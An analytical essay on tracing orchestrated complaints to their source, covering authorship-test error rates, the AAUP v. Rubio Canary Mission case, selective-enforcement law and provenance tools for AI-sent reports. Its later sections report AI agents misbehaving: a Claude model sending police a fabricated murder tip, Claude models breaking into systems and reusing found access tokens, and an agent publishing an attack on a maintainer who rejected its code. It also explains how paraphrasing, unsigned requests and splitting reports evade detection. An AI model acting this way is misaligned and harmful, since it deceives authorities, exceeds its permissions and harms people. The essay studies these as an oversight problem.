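Even a test that is rarely wrong about two texts produces many errors when an office applies it to every pair. Suppose an office has 1,000 reports, 20 of them by one author and the rest by 980 different people. They form 499,500 pairs (1,000 × 999 / 2), of which only 190 (20 × 19 / 2) share an author. A test that finds half of the same-author pairs and wrongly links 0.1 percent of the others would produce 95 true links and about 500 false ones, so about five out of six links would be wrong.

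The problem gets worse as the number of reports grows. With 10,000 reports, including the same 20 by one author, there would still be 95 true links, but about 50,000 false ones.

Lermen and colleagues faced a related problem, because many anonymous accounts have no match among the candidates at all. They give a formula for the precision in that situation:

precision = π*T* / (π*T* + π*M* + (1 − π)*F*)

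Here π is the share of accounts that have a match. Of those accounts, *T* is the share the method matches correctly and *M* is the share it matches incorrectly. *F* is the share of accounts without a match for which the method still proposes one. When π is tiny, the result depends almost entirely on *F*.

The researchers report that their method would still find about 9 percent of matches at 90 percent precision even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. That would require *F* to be no more than about one in a million, which they could not establish by testing only 5,000 accounts without a match. If *F* were really one in 5,000, or one expected error in their test, the precision would be about 4 percent. An office that expects orchestration to be rare would need a very large number of honest reports to measure its error rate.

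Looking for groups of links helps a great deal if the errors are independent. In the example with 1,000 reports, each of the orchestrator's 20 reports would have true links to nine or ten of the others, while a typical honest report would have about one false link. Triangles, meaning three reports that all link to one another, separate the two kinds of report even better. The orchestrator's reports contain 1,140 sets of three, and each set forms a triangle with probability 0.5³, so there would be about 143 triangles on average. The whole pile contains about 166 million sets of three, but three false links form a triangle with probability only 0.001³, so there would be about 0.17 false triangles on average.

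Large volumes of fake text are easier to trace for the same reason. In *Search Rank Fraud De-Anonymization in Online Systems*, Rahman, Hernandez and colleagues (2018) attributed fake app reviews to the accounts of workers on freelance job sites. For 97.5 percent of the apps, they correctly identified at least one of the people who wrote the fake reviews. Those workers sold reviews for a living, so they left far more material to connect than someone who files 20 complaints.

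The search for groups fails when errors are not independent. Suppose 40 honest people had the same assistant write their reports, and the test links half of all pairs among them. Their reports would form about 1,235 triangles, nearly nine times as many as the orchestrator's reports would form, so the investigator would find the honest group first. People who share a first language, a profession or a template from a tenants' group could produce the same effect on a smaller scale. Iannucci and colleagues ran into the same problem with social media accounts.

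It also fails when the true links are too sparse. If rewriting cut the share of true pairs the test finds from 50 to 5 percent, the orchestrator's reports would contain nine or ten links but only about 0.14 triangles on average. Chance produces roughly as many triangles in the whole pile. If the orchestrator sent two reports to each of ten offices, no office could find a triangle among them.

### What a court would ask

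In American federal courts, a judge decides whether an expert's evidence is reliable enough to use. According to Mikros, the standard comes from two cases, *Daubert* (1993) and *Kumho Tire* (1999), and the judge considers:

- whether anyone can test the method
- whether other experts have reviewed it
- its known or potential error rate
- whether there are standards for applying it
- how widely specialists accept it

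An expert who claimed that one person had written thirty short complaints would probably find the error rate hardest to establish. None of these experiments measured it on complaint forms, and a rate measured on scientific reviews or Reddit comments does not apply to them. The true rate may also vary between groups of people. Mikros cites a study in which the same people wrote on the same topics in English and Greek, and the test was more accurate in English.

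A model's own confidence can't replace a measured error rate. In the tests on public texts, Fable 5.2 named the right author 87 percent of the time when it reported confidence of 25 percent or more. But of the five models that Desai and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported the highest average confidence and was the least accurate. A judge would need error rates for the particular model, measured on texts like those in the case.

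An office does not have to meet this standard before looking at its own records. It could treat a dense group of links as a reason to check whether the reports came from the same device or account, and rely on those records if it later had to prove anything. But officials should not delay or reject a report on the basis of a link, because in the example above about 620 of the 980 honest reporters would have at least one false link.

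### The danger to honest reporters

Anyone who obtains a complaint's text, including the landlord or employer it concerns, can run the same tests. The landlord's task is also much easier than the office's, because a landlord with twelve tenants and a folder of their emails has a short list of suspects and samples of their writing. An investigator of thirty anonymous reports would have neither. *SALA* did best under similar conditions, although it had far more text by each author.

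Exposure can cause serious harm, even in academia. Wang and Luo describe a software flaw that revealed the names of anonymous reviewers at a large machine learning conference in 2025. Reports of harassment, intimidation and attempted bribery followed. Tenants and employees who report violations often have more to lose than academics.

People who write in their own words and have published a lot online are most at risk of being identified. They may include campaigners and journalists who report real dangers. Desai and colleagues note that deleting old posts does not remove them from models already trained on them, and that models rarely refuse to guess an author. An orchestrator who has AI write every report is at much less risk. Wider use of these methods would therefore expose many honest reporters while missing the more careful orchestrators.

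Office staff are unlikely to notice which complaints could reveal who wrote them. In an experiment with closely related scientific experts, *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) found that models could infer authorship from very short texts when human reviewers could not. To protect complainants, an office could give the accused a summary in its own words. That would remove most of the writer's style, but the rewriting experiments found that the content could still identify the writer. Staff would also have to leave out details that only a few people could know, though the accused may need some of them to answer the complaint.

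## A private list behind deportation cases: AAUP v. Rubio

A lawsuit can reveal where an enforcement body got the names of the people it investigated, without a comparison of writing styles. In March 2025 the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and other academic groups sued the US government over its arrests of foreign students and academics who had joined pro-Palestinian protests. The case showed that immigration officials had told their analysts to work through more than 5,000 names listed on Canary Mission, a website whose anonymous operators publish profiles of critics of Israel. The operators say they document people who promote hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews.

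### From a website to an arrest

The trial judge, Young (2025), described in *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law* how the names led to arrests. In January 2025, President Trump had issued two executive orders, one on foreigners who support terrorism and one on antisemitism. In early March, senior officials at Homeland Security Investigations, part of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), told their head of intelligence, Peter Hatch, to look into campus protesters. Someone in the department's leadership also told Hatch to review everyone on Canary Mission's site, which he had never heard of.

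Hatch's usual staff could not get through so many names quickly, so the office formed a "Tiger Team" with analysts from units that dealt with terrorism, cybercrime and global trade. They wrote dossiers on 100 to 200 people, less than 5 percent of the names. Normally the office wrote dossiers on everyone it reviewed, but this time it wrote them only on people who had taken part in protests.

The dossiers went to another ICE division, led by Andre Watson, who signed letters referring people to the State Department. John Armstrong, the department's senior consular official, could revoke a student's visa himself. For permanent residents, he sent a recommendation to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Rubio could declare people deportable if he had reasonable grounds to believe their presence might seriously harm American foreign policy. To deport someone for lawful opinions, he had to determine personally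 that a "compelling" foreign policy interest was at stake.

This could happen quickly. ICE completed its dossier on Mahmoud Khalil, a permanent resident who had helped lead protests at Columbia University, on 6 March 2025. Watson signed the referral the next day. On 8 March Armstrong made his recommendation, Rubio adopted it, and agents arrested Khalil in the lobby of his apartment building. Armstrong had relied only on the dossier and the referral letter. He warned Rubio that Homeland Security had found no other ground for deporting Khalil and that courts might examine the decision closely. In a separate case, the government had identified only four instances before 2025 of the power Rubio used, none concerning speech in the United States.

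Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student at Tufts University, had co-written an opinion article criticising the university's response to student resolutions about Israel. According to AAUP's *Plaintiffs-Appellees’/Cross-Appellants’ Principal and Response Brief* (2026), her dossier included the article and her Canary Mission profile. The State Department acknowledged in a memo that Homeland Security had supplied no evidence that she had engaged in antisemitic activity or publicly supported a terrorist organisation. Armstrong wrote "actions, not words" in the margin and revoked her visa.

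The plaintiffs examined five cases in detail. Agents arrested four of the five people, and the fifth, Yunseo Chung, obtained a court order before they could arrest her. JTA's *Deportation filing confirms that Trump officials used Canary Mission list* (2025) reports that by July 2025 judges had ordered the release of all the prominent activists agents had arrested, and that none of them faced criminal charges.

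### How the source came out

According to the Associated Press' *A Recap of the Trial Over the Trump Administration's Crackdown*, people had suspected since March 2025 that officials were using Canary Mission, but the site denied working with them. The government first gave the court only minimal information about the five cases. Young ordered it to disclose more, and at the trial in July 2025 he heard 15 witnesses and admitted 250 exhibits. The documents included the dossiers, referral letters and memos, which the court made public in January 2026, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, whose lawyers represent the plaintiffs.

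Hatch testified that "many of the names or even most of the names" came from Canary Mission. JTA also cites a Politico report that he attributed more than 75 percent of the deportation referrals to Canary Mission. Other names came from Betar, a right-wing Zionist group, and from Hatch's superiors. Betar had told the Associated Press that it gave officials its own list, with Khalil at the top.

Hatch added that several sources had named the same protesters. The lists may have overlapped because protest leaders are well known or because one group copied from another, so the overlap was not necessarily independent confirmation. Young found that in at least one case, a significant source supporting the allegations from Canary Mission's list seemed to be Canary Mission's own article, so an official who counted the list and the article separately would be counting one source twice.

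The lawsuit did not uncover everything. Hatch could not remember who had told him to use the site. He did not know who ran it, and said the government did not treat it as an "authoritative source", according to The Hill's *Student protesters selected for investigation drawn from pro-Israel website*. The government refused to disclose much of what officials had discussed at meetings with the White House. News reports and tax filings have linked Canary Mission to a nonprofit in Israel, but journalists who visited its address found a locked, apparently empty building.

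Disclosure worked here because the officials knew they were using a shared list. In the case of the thirty campaigners, officials could hand over every document and testify honestly without revealing an orchestrator, because they would know only thirty apparently unconnected names. The campaigners' lawyers would then have to demand records from telephone companies or email providers. They would have to suspect that the cases were connected before they could ask a court for any of this. In *AAUP v. Rubio* the plaintiffs already had reason to suspect a connection, because officials had announced the arrests and promised more.

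### How the court inferred the purpose

Young had to decide whether the officials had wanted to punish people for their views. He did not rely on statistics about whom they targeted, which would have added little because Canary Mission had chosen the people on its list for their views.

He inferred from several kinds of evidence that they had. Rubio had publicly promised to revoke the visas and green cards of "Hamas supporters", and Trump had called Khalil's arrest "the first arrest of many to come". Officials routinely described campus protests about Palestine as "pro-Hamas". Armstrong had received no guidance on what counted as antisemitism and regarded the distinction between opposing Israel and opposing Jews as "a dodge". The State Department states on its own website that criticism of Israel similar to criticism of other countries is not antisemitic.

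Young also noted that officials approved almost every name the analysts passed on, and he saw virtually no evidence that anyone had seriously asked whether political speech alone could count as support for terrorism. He treated the use of anonymous lists of protesters as further evidence of intent, although he accepted that the agency sometimes acts on anonymous tips in other cases.

The government's witnesses all denied a policy of deporting people for their opinions. Armstrong called the idea "silly" and testified that the State Department was applying long-standing immigration law. Maureen Smith, another official there, said that revoking a protester's visa would depend on all the facts of the case. Hatch testified that his office had independently verified the information, and the government argued that it had taken action against few of the people on the original list.

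Young found that the officials had meant "to target a few for speaking out" and frighten other foreigners who supported the Palestinians into silence, though he agreed that they had not intended to deport everyone in that group. Several professors testified that the arrests did frighten people into silence. One cancelled trips abroad and stopped work on an article about Hamas and Israel.

Hatch said the analysts dropped most leads because they could not find ties to the protests, so the people who remained were more active in protest than the original group. Many of those dropped may also have been American citizens, whom the government cannot deport. The small number of dossiers is therefore not good evidence of careful, case-by-case enforcement, as it would be if the analysts had kept only people who seemed to have broken the law.

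The court examined only five of the 100 to 200 dossiers, including some of the best-known cases, which may not be typical. Even so, the officials' public statements are consistent with how they handled these five cases, and Young found that the evidence met a higher standard of proof than civil cases usually require.

### The remedy and the appeal

On 22 January 2026 Young declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. He created a "remedial sanction" instead of issuing the injunction the plaintiffs had requested. It covered noncitizens who belonged to AAUP or the Middle East Studies Association when the case began. If the government changed such a person's immigration status, the court would presume retaliation for the person's speech. The government could rebut this by showing that it had an appropriate reason, according to Bloomberg Government's *Noem, Rubio Slammed for ‘Breathtaking’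 Free Speech Plot*.

Legal Reader reported that members could benefit from the sanction only if they proved that their immigration status had not expired and that they had committed no crime after 30 September 2025. The sanction therefore did not help a protester who had overstayed a visa, even if officials had looked for the overstay only because of the protest. Such a protester would be in much the same position as the thirty campaigners.

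The government appealed to the First Circuit in February 2026. The plaintiffs also appealed, seeking an injunction instead of the sanction, which they had not asked for and do not defend. They point out that the government does not explicitly contest Young's findings of fact, although the administration still denies having such a policy, according to Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Urges Appeals Court to Uphold Ruling Invalidating Trump Policy*. The government filed a further brief on 29 October 2026, according to Knight First Amendment Institute's *Government's Response and Reply* (2026), and the appeal is still pending.

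In August 2026 another federal judge, Noël Wise, ruled against policies of deporting foreign students for their speech (Spitalniak, 2026, *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*).

### When the violation is real

The case differs from the main problem in two ways. Canary Mission's site was public and the officials knew they were using it, although its operators hid their identities. Much of what the protesters had done was lawful speech, whereas the thirty campaigners broke the rules. Chung's case is the closest to the campaigners', because police had charged her with trespass and other offences at a demonstration, and Rubio cited her unlawful activity as well as her part in the protests.

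American courts make it hard for people who have broken a rule to escape the penalty by showing that officials enforced it selectively. David Wayte, the defendant in *Wayte v. United States* (1985), had refused to register for a possible military draft and had written to the government to say so. Hundreds of thousands of other men had also not registered, but the government prosecuted only those who had reported themselves or been reported by others, and who still refused after a warning. Officials knew that most of the men they prosecuted under this policy would be open opponents of the draft.

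The Supreme Court upheld Wayte's prosecution. A defendant must show that the enforcement had a discriminatory effect and that officials chose their policy at least partly *because of* its effect on a group, not merely *in spite of* it. The government had treated everyone it knew about the same way, including men who had not protested, and it dropped the matter if a protester registered.

This is a serious obstacle for the campaigners. An office that fines everyone whose reported breach it confirms can truthfully say that it treats all reported people alike. The orchestrator chose whom to report before the office became involved. A rule that punished the office for that choice would also make it risky to rely on complaints, since complainants always choose whom to report.

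*United States v. Armstrong* (1996) makes it difficult even to get the documents that might prove official bias. Christopher Armstrong (no connection to the State Department official) and others faced federal crack cocaine charges in Los Angeles and argued that prosecutors had singled them out because they were Black. Their lawyers offered evidence that in all 24 crack cases the local federal public defender's office had closed in 1991, the defendant was Black. A lower court ordered the government to explain how it chose its cases, but the Supreme Court held that the defendants had not shown enough to justify the order. They first had to produce some evidence that prosecutors could have charged similar people of another race and had not.

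Like the targeting test, this rule needs a comparison group, but the government may hold much of the evidence for one. The campaigners would have one advantage over the drug defendants, because they could photograph other unlicensed signs in the same street. But if the office replied that nobody had reported those signs, the photographs would not show that its officials had discriminated.

The plaintiffs in AAUP v. Rubio were challenging a general practice in a civil suit, not defending themselves against a criminal charge, and they obtained documents that a defendant in Armstrong's position might never have seen.

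The rule is stricter still for people facing deportation. *Reno v. American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee* (1999) concerned eight noncitizens whom the government linked to the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine. The government tried to deport several of them for routine breaches, such as overstaying a visa, and they argued that it had chosen them for their politics. The Supreme Court held that someone in the country unlawfully generally has no constitutional right to use selective enforcement as a defence against deportation, partly because such claims would delay deportation and so prolong the violation. It left open a possible exception for rare cases of "outrageous" discrimination.

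Most of the people in *AAUP v. Rubio* had permanent residence or valid visas until officials acted against them, so they were not in the position the Court described. If Canary Mission had listed only people who had overstayed their visas, those people would have had a much weaker defence, even if the operators had chosen every name because of the person's opinions.

Young worried about a similar gap in the government's proposed test, which would have required the plaintiffs to show that officials lacked valid grounds for acting. Under that test, he reasoned, officials could deport people selectively to silence others, as long as they sometimes found "other, perhaps trivial, reasons" for the removals. He instead applied a test that lets plaintiffs challenge the enforcement of a neutral law if they prove that officials intended to suppress a viewpoint. This could protect the campaigners from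 hostile officials, but it would not help them if officials accepted a hostile stranger's reports in good faith.

### Whose motive counts

In *Hartman v. Moore* (2006), William Moore, a businessman who had lobbied against the US Postal Service's policies, claimed that postal inspectors had retaliated by persuading a prosecutor to charge him. The Supreme Court held that Moore had to show there was no probable cause for the charges, meaning no reasonable grounds to believe he had committed a crime. One reason was that the inspectors allegedly held the grudge, but the prosecutor made the decision to charge him. A prosecutor with good grounds might have charged Moore anyway.

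An orchestrator is further from the decision than the inspectors, who at least worked for the government. The confirmed breaches would also give the office good grounds to act. Under this reasoning, a private sender's motive does not become the agency's just because the report led to a fine.

The requirement to show a lack of probable cause has exceptions. Young cited *Lozman v. Riviera Beach* (2018), in which the Supreme Court did not apply the requirement to a claim that a city had an official policy of retaliation. In *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), the Court made another exception, for arrests over conduct that police usually ignore, and gave jaywalking as an example. An unlicensed sign is similarly minor. But both exceptions concern retaliation by officials, and an inspector who follows up every complaint is not retaliating against anyone.

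It is harder to judge an office that discovers the orchestrator's purpose and carries on. *Wayte* suggests that knowing whom a policy will hurt is different from wanting to hurt them. An inspector who keeps visiting the reported signs because one might fall is still acting for safety. But the Court was stricter about private prejudice in *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), after a Florida judge had removed a child from a white mother because society might disapprove of her marriage to a Black man. The Court held that private biases may be beyond the law's reach, but "the law cannot, directly or indirectly, give them effect".

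The campaigners could argue that the office was giving effect to the orchestrator's bias. The office could answer that the Florida judge had no reason to act except the prejudice, while the office had thirty confirmed breaches. That answer is convincing when the breach is a dangerous sign, but much less convincing when it is accounts filed eleven days late, if the office would never have pursued them otherwise and now knows why somebody reported them.

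Officials who seek out a biased source are in a different position, because they chose it. Young could ask why officials had picked this list and what they did with it, without having to show that Canary Mission and the government had worked together or to attribute the operators' motives to anyone else.

Young also warned that officials could turn other bodies against the president's opponents, including the Federal Home Loan Mortgage Corporation. In 2025 its chairman, William Pulte, who also ran the Federal Housing Finance Agency, sent the Justice Department accusations of mortgage fraud against several people at odds with Trump, including New York's attorney general, Letitia James; Senator Adam Schiff; Congressman Eric Swalwell; and Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. Most of the accusations were that they had misdescribed homes, for instance as a main residence, to get better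 loan terms. All four denied wrongdoing. Pulte made the referrals openly, so the targets could challenge his motives from the start. He was also much easier to connect to the government's purposes than an anonymous website, because he was a federal official. A grand jury indicted James in October 2025, but a judge dismissed the case the following month because the prosecutor's appointment was unlawful. The judge did not rule on the accusation or on James's claim that the prosecution was vindictive. In December two grand juries declined to indict her again. By the end of 2025, prosecutors had not charged Schiff, Swalwell or Cook.

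## Reports sent by AI agents, and ways to mark their source

The officials in *AAUP v. Rubio* could testify about Canary Mission because they knew where their list came from. But an office that receives a report from an AI agent (a program that can use websites and other tools by itself) may not even know that software sent it. In a 2026 case, the police had the report, but the record of what had sent it was with the AI's developer.

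### A false tip about a murder

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's AI models, submitted a tip through PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police ask the public for information about unsolved killings. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out, and one of those pages had the tip form. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting "anything destructive", but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

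The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the page gave no description of a suspect. The model also asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone for a purpose, though it says this view may change.

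An officer reading the tip would have seen three vague sentences from an anonymous sender. The missing description gave the officer a reason to doubt the tip, but not to suspect software, since a human witness might have heard a description elsewhere. The site may have logged a network address, as the FCC did for comments, but an address would not have shown whether a person had typed the tip.

No officer read the tip at the time. The police found it in the website's records only after Anthropic told them about it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It was marked as spam, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) adds that it never reached the unit that vets tips. Officials did not explain why. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the notification email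 went to spam, which would suggest an ordinary mail filter. If the filter flagged the tip because its contact fields were empty, it could also be discarding tips from frightened witnesses who leave them blank.

Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say the company told them nine days later, on 7 October, and met them the next day. Anthropic says it told them on 8 October, as soon as it had finished its technical review. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Most of it came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, so better monitoring would have helped more than faster notification.

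The tip was one of several cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that it had notified every government agency involved. It also ended the automated test and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

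An earlier investigation shows how much work it can take to search a developer's records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of a model's work) and found three cases. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with the outside evaluator METR, it noticed that the search had missed some in which the model had internet access. One of those contained the fourth case. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million (about 2 percent) that the scan flagged. This search found no further cases as serious as the four.

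This kind of search would have more trouble with the thirty reports about campaigners. A reviewer can recognise a break-in or an invented witness statement from a single transcript, but a transcript in which an agent accurately reports an unlicensed sign contains nothing wrong. The developer would have to compare transcripts, notice that the agent kept reporting opponents of AI, and treat a series of lawful reports as a problem.

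### An agent that attacked a software maintainer

Unlike the Philadelphia tip, a blog post published by an AI agent in February 2026 targeted someone who had got in the agent's way, though the case involved no enforcement body. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the widely used charting program matplotlib, had rejected a code contribution from the agent, called MJ Rathbun, for a task the project had set aside for human newcomers. The agent then searched his record and published the post, which named him and accused him of rejecting the code out of prejudice and insecurity. It later posted an apology.

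Shambaugh described the affair in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) and several later posts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that anyone can install to let a language model act through its own accounts. Shambaugh could see the agent's GitHub account and blog, but neither contained the name of the person who ran it. From the times of its public activity, he found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack about eight hours in. That is good evidence of automation, but it does not show whether a person had ordered the attack, since someone could have done that in one message and then left the agent running.

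The operator eventually contacted Shambaugh anonymously, called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The agent's personality file described it as a programming "God" and included instructions to hold strong opinions and not back down. Shambaugh estimated a chance of about 75 percent that the agent had acted without direction. Most of the evidence for this came from the operator, who had a reason to blame the software.

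Even a court order to one AI company might not have revealed much. The operator had run the agent on a separate virtual machine and switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

The agent in effect did part of an orchestrator's work when it searched public records for material to use against Shambaugh, who had refused it. It published the result under one visible name, to readers who could not fine Shambaugh. The Philadelphia model sent a report to a body with real power, but was not targeting anyone. In no published case has an agent both targeted someone and reported them to such a body. Anthropic found that each of the four security incidents involved a single copy of Claude, which neither coordinated with other agents nor tried to hide what it had done.

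### Identifiers for agents

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier, somewhat like an aircraft's registration number. The identifier could cover a single conversation or a longer-lived agent. Anyone dealing with the agent could use it to look up, for example, which company runs the system, whom to contact if it malfunctions and whether it has caused earlier incidents. The company would issue the identifier, and websites would have to ask for it.

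An enforcement body would learn most from an identifier that stayed the same across reports. If an agent had a new one for every conversation, thirty reports would carry thirty identifiers, and only the company could connect them. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to identify the user as well. The agent would carry one digital token that identifies its user, a second that identifies the agent, and a third that states what the user has authorised it to do. An office that received all three could see that one person's agent had sent ten complaints. But it could also see the name of a tenant who had asked an assistant to report a landlord. A safer version would replace the name with a code that stays the same for each user at that office but is meaningless elsewhere.

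An identifier needs protection against forgery, because an agent could otherwise enter any number. Web Bot Auth, a scheme for signing web requests, provides this protection. The company running an agent creates two linked keys, keeps one secret, and publishes the other on its website. Each time the agent contacts a site, the company's software uses the secret key to sign part of the request, including the site's name and the signature's expiry time. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. Nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature, and a copied signature won't work on a different site because the site's name is part of what the company signs.

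If Anthropic's test had signed its requests and the Philadelphia site had checked the signatures, the site could have blocked the tip or labelled it as coming from an Anthropic agent. With that label, the police could have called the company in July. But a small public website is unlikely to check signatures unless its hosting company does it automatically.

In late 2026, signing is still voluntary. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has had a group working on the scheme since 2025. OpenAI signs the requests of its ChatGPT agent, and the network company Cloudflare can check signatures for the websites it protects. Many agents do not sign their requests. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that most did not disclose to outsiders by default that they were AI.

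A signature disappears if the agent writes a complaint and a person pastes it into the form, because the request then comes from an ordinary browser. An agent on private hardware can also leave its requests unsigned. The office cannot treat a missing signature as suspicious, since nearly all human visitors lack one.

Agents can also use somebody else's credentials. Bot Mutiny describes a case from Anthropic's report in which Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to send requests directly to the server behind the map. The server's log would have shown requests with the map's own tokens. A secret signing key is harder to find than a token in a settings file, but an agent that gained access to such a key could sign as its owner.

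### Watermarks in the text

A statistical watermark is in the choice of words, so it can survive copying and pasting. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, describes a simple version. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a score. Before choosing one, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. Readers don't notice because several words would usually fit and the lists change at every step.

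Someone with the key can later recreate the lists and count the green tokens. If the lists are of equal size, about half the tokens in unmarked text will be green by chance. The test statistic for a text of *T* tokens, of which *G* are green, is

z = (*G* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4)

which measures how many standard deviations the count is above what chance predicts.

The Philadelphia tip had about 30 words, or perhaps 36 tokens. If a watermark made two thirds of the tokens green, the tip would have 24 green tokens, for a *z* of 2. Unmarked text of the same length would have 24 or more about 3.3 percent of the time, so an office that tested 10,000 complaints of that length written by people would get about 330 false alarms. If the texts were ten times as long, only about one in eight billion unmarked texts would have at least the same share of green tokens.

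An office could overcome the length problem by pooling reports that it had already grouped for another reason. Thirty reports the length of the tip contain 1,080 tokens, and if 720 of them are green, *z* is about 11. The reports must not keep repeating the same phrases, because a repeated pair of tokens always gives the same result and adds no evidence. Like a test of style, the pooled test would identify the model but not its user.

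A watermark could in principle carry an account number as well. Telling a million accounts apart takes about 20 bits. If each token has the intended colour two thirds of the time, each can carry at most about 0.08 bits, so the number would need at least 245 tokens, nearly seven times the length of the Philadelphia tip. Anyone with the key and the company's customer list could also identify every honest complainant who had used the service.

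Rewriting weakens a watermark by replacing the chosen tokens. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues tested this in a second paper, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023). After people had heavily paraphrased a text, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to find the mark with a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. That is around 600 words, far more than most people write about a sign. Official forms are hard to watermark even without rewriting, because a model entering an address and a date has no choice of words in which to hide a mark.

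The developer has to add the watermark, and someone with the key has to run the detector. Publishing the key would let anyone check a complaint, but would also help people remove or forge the mark. Google has gone furthest in watermarking text. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's method, SynthID-Text. Google tested it on nearly 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot, and users didn't rate the marked responses noticeably worse. Google has also published the code.

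Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way so that it can be detected as artificial, as far as this is technically feasible. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in May to give systems already on the market until 2 December, so it should now cover both old and new systems. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but not text.

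The European duty to mark AI-generated text will be of limited help to a complaints office. It exempts tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user wrote, so a complaint that a resident drafted and an assistant tidied up may carry no mark. A separate duty to tell readers that a text is AI-written applies to text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, so it does not cover a private complaint to a buildings office. Even where a mark is required, it has to show only that the text is artificial, not whose it is.

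The marking duty extends to open-source systems, but the software that adds a text watermark usually runs alongside the model. People who run a model on their own computers can switch that software off, and the office would then receive unmarked text, as it does from human writers.

### Proof that a person is behind a report

A personhood credential shows that a sender is a real person, rather than identifying an AI agent. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) set out two requirements in *Personhood credentials*. An issuer must give each person only one credential, and the person must be able to use it at different services without anyone being able to link the uses, even if the services and the issuer compare records.

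A government office or another trusted body would check that an applicant is a real person who does not already have a credential. The applicant's phone would then store a secret. When a complaints office asked for proof, the phone would use that secret to calculate a pseudonym for that office alone, along with a mathematical proof that the pseudonym came from a valid credential. The office would learn nothing else about the sender. If the same person complained again, the phone would produce the same pseudonym, so the office could tell whether ten complaints came from one resident or ten.

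In 2018, this would have let New York's buildings department see whether one person had reported 25 businesses on Eighth Avenue in a day, without learning who it was. A tenant who complained would also be far safer than under Florida's ban on anonymous complaints.

But preventing different services from connecting uses of the same credential also helps an orchestrator that divides its reports among them. If it spreads thirty reports over a dozen offices, with no more than three at each, three helpers with one credential each could send them all without any office seeing the same pseudonym twice. Letting the offices compare pseudonyms would expose the helpers, but it would also let officials follow an honest person from a complaint about a landlord to a request for medical help.

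A personhood credential describes the person who submits the report, so it works the same wherever the model runs. It doesn't show who found the breach or wrote the text. A volunteer who files an agent's report in good faith passes the check, and so does someone who rents out a credential for ten dollars. An issuer could limit renting by making credentials expire or by requiring a face scan each time, but this would make reporting harder for people without a suitable phone, and some would give up.

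No country yet makes personhood credentials a general condition for reporting violations. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, issues a private version to people who let a device scan their irises. EU countries must offer residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and the wallet rules allow for pseudonyms. But pseudonyms satisfy the first requirement only if the system stops one person from using several at the same office. People without official papers would have trouble with any credential that depends on such papers, and they include some of the tenants and workers most exposed to illegal conditions.

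### Searching developers' logs

Anthropic's transcript settled the Philadelphia case. With a lawful way to request such records, an investigator could send a suspicious complaint to an AI company and ask whether its models had produced the text. This would work without websites' cooperation or a visible mark, even if a person had pasted the text into the form. The records could also show what the user had asked for. A user's request to find breaches by thirty named campaigners would be much stronger evidence of orchestration than anything in the complaints.

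Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) tested the search in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. They stored 15 million model-generated texts, rewrote some of them with another model, and searched the collection for entries close in meaning to the rewrites. The search recognised between 80 and 97 percent of the rewritten texts while wrongly matching 1 percent of human-written ones. At that rate, it would wrongly match about 100 of every 10,000 complaints that people had written themselves. The search would probably do worse on short complaints about the same kind of sign, because they all mean nearly the same thing.

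The investigator has to know which company to ask. The earlier experiments found that style can suggest the company, but the operator of MJ Rathbun used models from several. Each company's log might then hold only a fragment, such as a search for somebody's old code or a request to make a paragraph angrier, that would look harmless on its own. An open-weight model on private hardware leaves no log with any developer, and the only record may be on the orchestrator's own disk.

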